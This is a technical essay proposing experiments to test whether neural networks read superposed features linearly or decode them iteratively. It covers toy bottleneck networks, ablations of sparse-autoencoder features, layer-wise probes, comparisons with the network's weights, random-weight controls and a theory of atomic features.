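In a small network we can choose the features ourselves. Suppose each input has 10 active features out of 1,000, all at strength 1. A linear map compresses them into a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and several wide layers must compute which features are present. We train the network repeatedly, making the bottleneck narrower each time, until the network can no longer identify the features.

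The earlier calculations for random directions suggest testing widths between 100 and 200, where a network limited to linear reading should fail but one that removes interference could still succeed. With a threshold of 0.5, linear reading gives about 0.8 false alarms per input at a width of 400, 13 at 200 and 56 at 100. Nonlinear recovery needs about 46 dimensions if its unknown constant is 1, and 92 if it is 2.

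A trained network will probably choose better directions than random ones, so these numbers only give a starting range. At each width, we should also fit the best linear decoder to the bottleneck and run an iterative decoder with the true dictionary, which we know here. If the network reads features linearly, it should fail at the same width as the linear decoder. If it decodes them iteratively, it should keep working at narrower widths, and adding layers after the bottleneck should lower the minimum width further. The test inputs should include unusual combinations of features with overlapping directions, because the gap between linear and nonlinear reading is smaller on typical combinations.

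The main confound is that the network may fail for reasons unrelated to reading. Narrowing every layer would also remove weights that the network needs for computing, so only the bottleneck should shrink. Training may also miss a solution that exists, so success below the linear limit is more informative than failure. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites Kong and colleagues (2025), who found that, with the number of parameters fixed, networks with less interference between features performed better. Interference evidently hurt the networks' performance, so they were not removing all of it.

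The closest experiment is in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which trains a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. In an earlier version of this task, a network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then traced this apparent success to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed the features together in the target.

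With the mixing gone, the result depended on the training loss. Under the usual squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions and dropped the rest. Under the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it approximated all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. The network then separated the features with a linear map, as the linear view predicts, but it had only one hidden layer, so it had no way to do anything else. The choice of loss still matters for our test, because a network that drops half its features could look like one that can't read them.

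### Test 2: ablate features that only an iterative method finds

We would train an SAE and an iterative dictionary on the same activations from a language model. Both should use the same text, because an SAE can lack a feature because of its training text rather than its encoder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a study in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text formatted as chats had them.

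To count as found only by iteration, a feature should have no close match in SAEs of several sizes and random seeds. A linear probe trained to predict the feature's iterative codes should also fail. If the probe succeeds, a linear encoder could have found the feature, even though this SAE did not.

We then ablate these features, along with ordinary SAE features and random directions, matching all three groups for how often they are active and for the length of the vector removed. We should also choose the random directions to match how the activations vary, since later layers may ignore a direction along which activations hardly vary.

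The experiments should test whether ablating a feature has a selective effect, because even a feature that nothing decodes can shift the token scores, so the size of the effect can't settle the question. Before each ablation, a researcher should predict from the feature's meaning which tokens will become less likely. For features found only by iteration, these predictions should be no more accurate than for random directions if the linear view is right, and about as accurate as for SAE features if the iterative view is right.

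*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) already uses some of these controls. It ablates groups of SAE features that seem to help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, and compares them with equally large groups that are active about as often and as strongly. Like Marks and colleagues, it keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. This is good evidence that the model depends on those features, but all of them came from SAEs, so the study doesn't compare encoders.

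A matching-pursuit SAE could supply the iterative features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds that the directions in such dictionaries overlap more overall than those in ReLU or TopK dictionaries, but that the features selected for a single input overlap less. Ablating one feature should therefore remove less of the other active features.

### Why an ablation can mislead

The biggest confounds of the second test apply to interventions in general.

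An intervention can produce an activation that no real input would, and later layers may respond to how unusual it is instead of to the missing feature. In one study of image generators, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, multiplying the strengths of SAE features caused visible artefacts in 43% to 61% of images. Replacing a feature's strength with its value on another real input is safer, as is checking that the edited activation is about as close to real activations as they are to each other. Even then, the new value may not fit with the other features on the input being edited, so the random directions should be edited and checked in the same way.

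Ablating a feature may have little effect because other, correlated features carry the same information. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that are active on only one token of the vocabulary, so the expected effect of each is clear. Deleting one lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. But with one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the token returned to within a factor of two of its former rank 96–98% of the time. A researcher who ablated one such feature at a time might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Ablating related features together addresses this, provided the random control removes the same number of directions.

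The opposite error is to attribute a neighbouring feature's effect to the feature being ablated. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Chanin and colleagues' work on feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words beginning with S does not activate on the word "short", but another feature, specific to that word, does. Ablating the specific feature cut the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6, while no other feature's effect reached 0.5. Ablation no longer had this effect once the researchers removed the general "starts with S" direction from the specific feature, so the original result was not strong evidence that the model uses a feature for "short" to spell the word. The control is to subtract suspected neighbours from a feature's direction and then repeat the ablation.

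With a poor dictionary, we may not be testing the intended feature. Shi and colleagues report that Bal (2026) found SAE features in synthetic data that pointed in the right direction but were never active when the true feature was present. An iterative method can also activate a false feature to compensate for the error left by a slightly wrong direction. We therefore need to test each method on planted features whose effects we know, and to use an iterative dictionary that recovers them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* shows that using a better solver with a bad dictionary is not enough.

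Another useful check is whether a result depends on the random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes ablating a feature in one SAE, ablating its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and comparing the changes in the output. Call these changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$. In effect, the match passes if

$$\frac{\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}\le 0.25$$

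A matched effect just passes the test if it has the same direction and half the size. If the two effects are equally large, their directions may differ by up to 29 degrees. The study applies this test to an image encoder, but it would work equally well for two iterative dictionaries of a language model. The study also considers replacing one feature with several, which is important because a dictionary trained from another seed may split the feature.

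### Test 3: follow a feature through later layers

If a network removes interference over several layers, a feature that no linear probe can read at first should become linearly readable later. In our plane with directions at 120 degrees, a simple encoder couldn't detect feature 1 when feature 2 was much stronger. We should look for such cases in a language model and fit a new linear probe at each later layer to predict the strength that the iterative method assigned to the feature. The probes should improve on the tokens where a strong neighbour had hidden the feature if the iterative view is right, but not if the linear view is.

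A layer could also produce the same result by recomputing the feature from other tokens. To rule this out, we can change the feature's strength at the original layer, hold the activations of the other tokens fixed, and check whether the later reading changes by the expected amount.

A feature can also move from one token to another. In Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's first letter has moved to the final token by layer 18, so a probe on the word itself would stop detecting it just before the model uses it. The probes therefore have to cover later tokens too, though the intervention should still alter only the original token.

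Alain and Bengio's probes also became more accurate from layer to layer, but they predicted image classes, which the network was trained to predict. This test needs features that the original activation already determines but that no linear map can read from it. Even if the network decodes them, it may not use the result, so the last step is to ablate the new, linearly readable version.

### Test 4: compare reading directions with the network's weights

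An SAE's reading directions are a guess at the directions that later layers read, and we can check this guess against those layers' weights. The simplest check is to find the neuron whose input weights have the highest cosine with each reading direction. Among 16,384 random neurons in 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine would be about 0.06 by chance. For attention heads, we can instead measure how much of a reading direction's squared length lies in the subspace that a head's query or key matrix reads. If the matrix has 128 rows, that share is about 3% for a random direction.

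A high cosine between a neuron's weights and a feature's reading direction can be misleading. Garg and colleagues show that the reading directions of different features can be highly correlated even when the features are readable, so a neuron may have a high cosine with several of these directions. A better test is to compute $w\cdot d_j$ for a neuron's weights $w$ and every feature direction $d_j$, and to look for neurons that respond to one feature but not to the features that occur with it.

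Many neurons may instead respond to mixtures, as those in the 50-neuron toy network do. We should then find the smallest number of neurons whose weight vectors combine to give a reading direction. That number means little unless we compare it with the number for random directions, because 16,384 weight vectors will normally span all 4,096 dimensions, so some combination of them gives any direction.

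The linear view predicts that the weights match the SAE's reading directions much better than they match random ones. The iterative view allows this too, but also predicts that some features are read across two or more layers, with later neurons subtracting the interference that earlier ones detect. That pattern would be hard to find from weights alone, so failing to find it would be weak evidence against the iterative view.

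The main confound is interference in the weights. Olah and colleagues (2025), as cited by Shi and colleagues, argue from toy models that the weights between features in superposition mix useful connections with accidental overlaps. They present this as a preliminary idea, but it means we should check any apparent connection with an ablation.

### Test 5: repeat everything with random weights

Hänni and colleagues' proof about random layers is a reason to interpret these tests cautiously, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small network trained to detect pairs of features. Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar pattern of readouts, and the weights the network normally learned improved the loss only by a constant factor. In Test 3, the probes could therefore improve even if the later layers had learned nothing about the feature.

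A fully random language model is a useful control, but its activations differ from the trained model's, so it needs its own dictionaries. We can make a closer comparison by keeping the trained weights up to the layer we study and randomising only the layers after it. The activations, dictionaries and codes then stay the same. If a result survives the randomisation, it can't be evidence that the later layers learned to use the features. We could randomise those layers by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which would keep the weights at a realistic size but destroy any structure they share.

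On either view, the selective ablation effects of Test 2 should disappear in this control, and the matches in Test 4 should fall to chance. Test 3 is the most informative. On the iterative view, the probes should improve more through the trained layers than through the random ones. For Test 1, the equivalent control freezes the layers after the bottleneck at random values and trains only the final linear map.

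### What the atomic theory adds

These tests need a list of candidate features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether there is a single correct list and how we could tell. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ "atomic" features, with non-negative strengths. They also assume one half of the restricted isometry property, that the dictionary never shrinks a code with up to $2K$ active features below a fixed fraction of its length. These assumptions guarantee that some function can recover the strengths, but the function doesn't have to be linear.

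Their uniqueness theorem adds a requirement that the data be rich, meaning that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions:

- No dictionary that fits every activation exactly can use fewer than $K$ features per input.
- One with the same size and sparsity must be the atomic dictionary itself, apart from the order of the features.
- A smaller one must use at least $2K$ features on some inputs. If 32 atoms are always enough, for example, it sometimes needs 64.

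Peng and colleagues explain this by analogy with inventing words. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might use one word for both, "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". When every combination occurs, it is more efficient to have separate words for the parts.

Some of this uniqueness comes from the definitions. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular features for "blue" and "square" and also a compound feature halfway between them. One unit of blue plus one of square, minus $\sqrt2$ of the compound, gives zero. The theorem's condition therefore excludes this dictionary whenever $K$ is at least 2, even if the network has a neuron that reads the compound as a single feature.

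Real SAEs don't fit activations exactly and probably have too few features. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries of size $m$ that have the right sparsity and a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all atoms ranked after the $m$-th. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 10,000 features will recover only on the order of 100 atoms. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and found that SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations.

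The theory makes three predictions, which they tested with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into embedding vectors:

- Common features should persist as SAEs grow. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine of at least 0.7.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
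- Large SAEs should recover both general and specific features. For nested categories such as words beginning with "a" and words beginning with "ab", recovery was best in the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. This no longer happened when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest, so the sparsity limit was probably responsible.

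These results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as arbitrary, and they suggest a further test for features that only an iterative method finds. If such a feature is an atom and common enough, it should reappear in larger iterative dictionaries and in ones trained on other text. If a common feature appears in only one of these dictionaries, there is reason to doubt that it is an atom.

The theory allows any method of computing the codes, so it doesn't favour linear encoders. In one case it favours iterative methods. When a dictionary has room for every atom, the best possible error is zero, so any method within a constant factor of the best must also have zero error. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem implies that a ReLU encoder can't achieve this if every combination of features occurs, but an iterative method could.

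The theory is less helpful for deciding which features a network uses. Persistent features could reflect regularities of the text that even a random network would preserve, and a comparison with principal components doesn't rule this out. The atoms also depend only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. Because an embedding is a model's final output, these experiments had no later layers in which to test whether the features are used. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments on residual streams, where a researcher could also ablate the persistent features.

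### Which result would damage which view

The table assumes that each result has passed the controls described above.

| Result | View it would damage |
|---|---|
| Deep networks work at widths where the best linear decoder fails | Linear view |
| Well-trained networks fail at the linear limit, however many layers follow | Iterative view |
| Ablating features found only by iteration has the predicted effects | Linear view |
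| Those ablations are no more selective than ablating random directions | Iterative view |
| Hidden features become linearly readable in trained later layers but not in random ones | Linear view |
| They become equally readable in random later layers | No view, but Test 3 would no longer support the iterative one |
| The network's weights match SAE reading directions no better than random ones | The claim that an SAE reads as the network does |
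| The weights select directions that neither dictionary contains | Any claim that either dictionary is complete |
| Common features found only by iteration don't persist across seeds, sizes and texts | The claim that iteration finds real features that SAEs miss |
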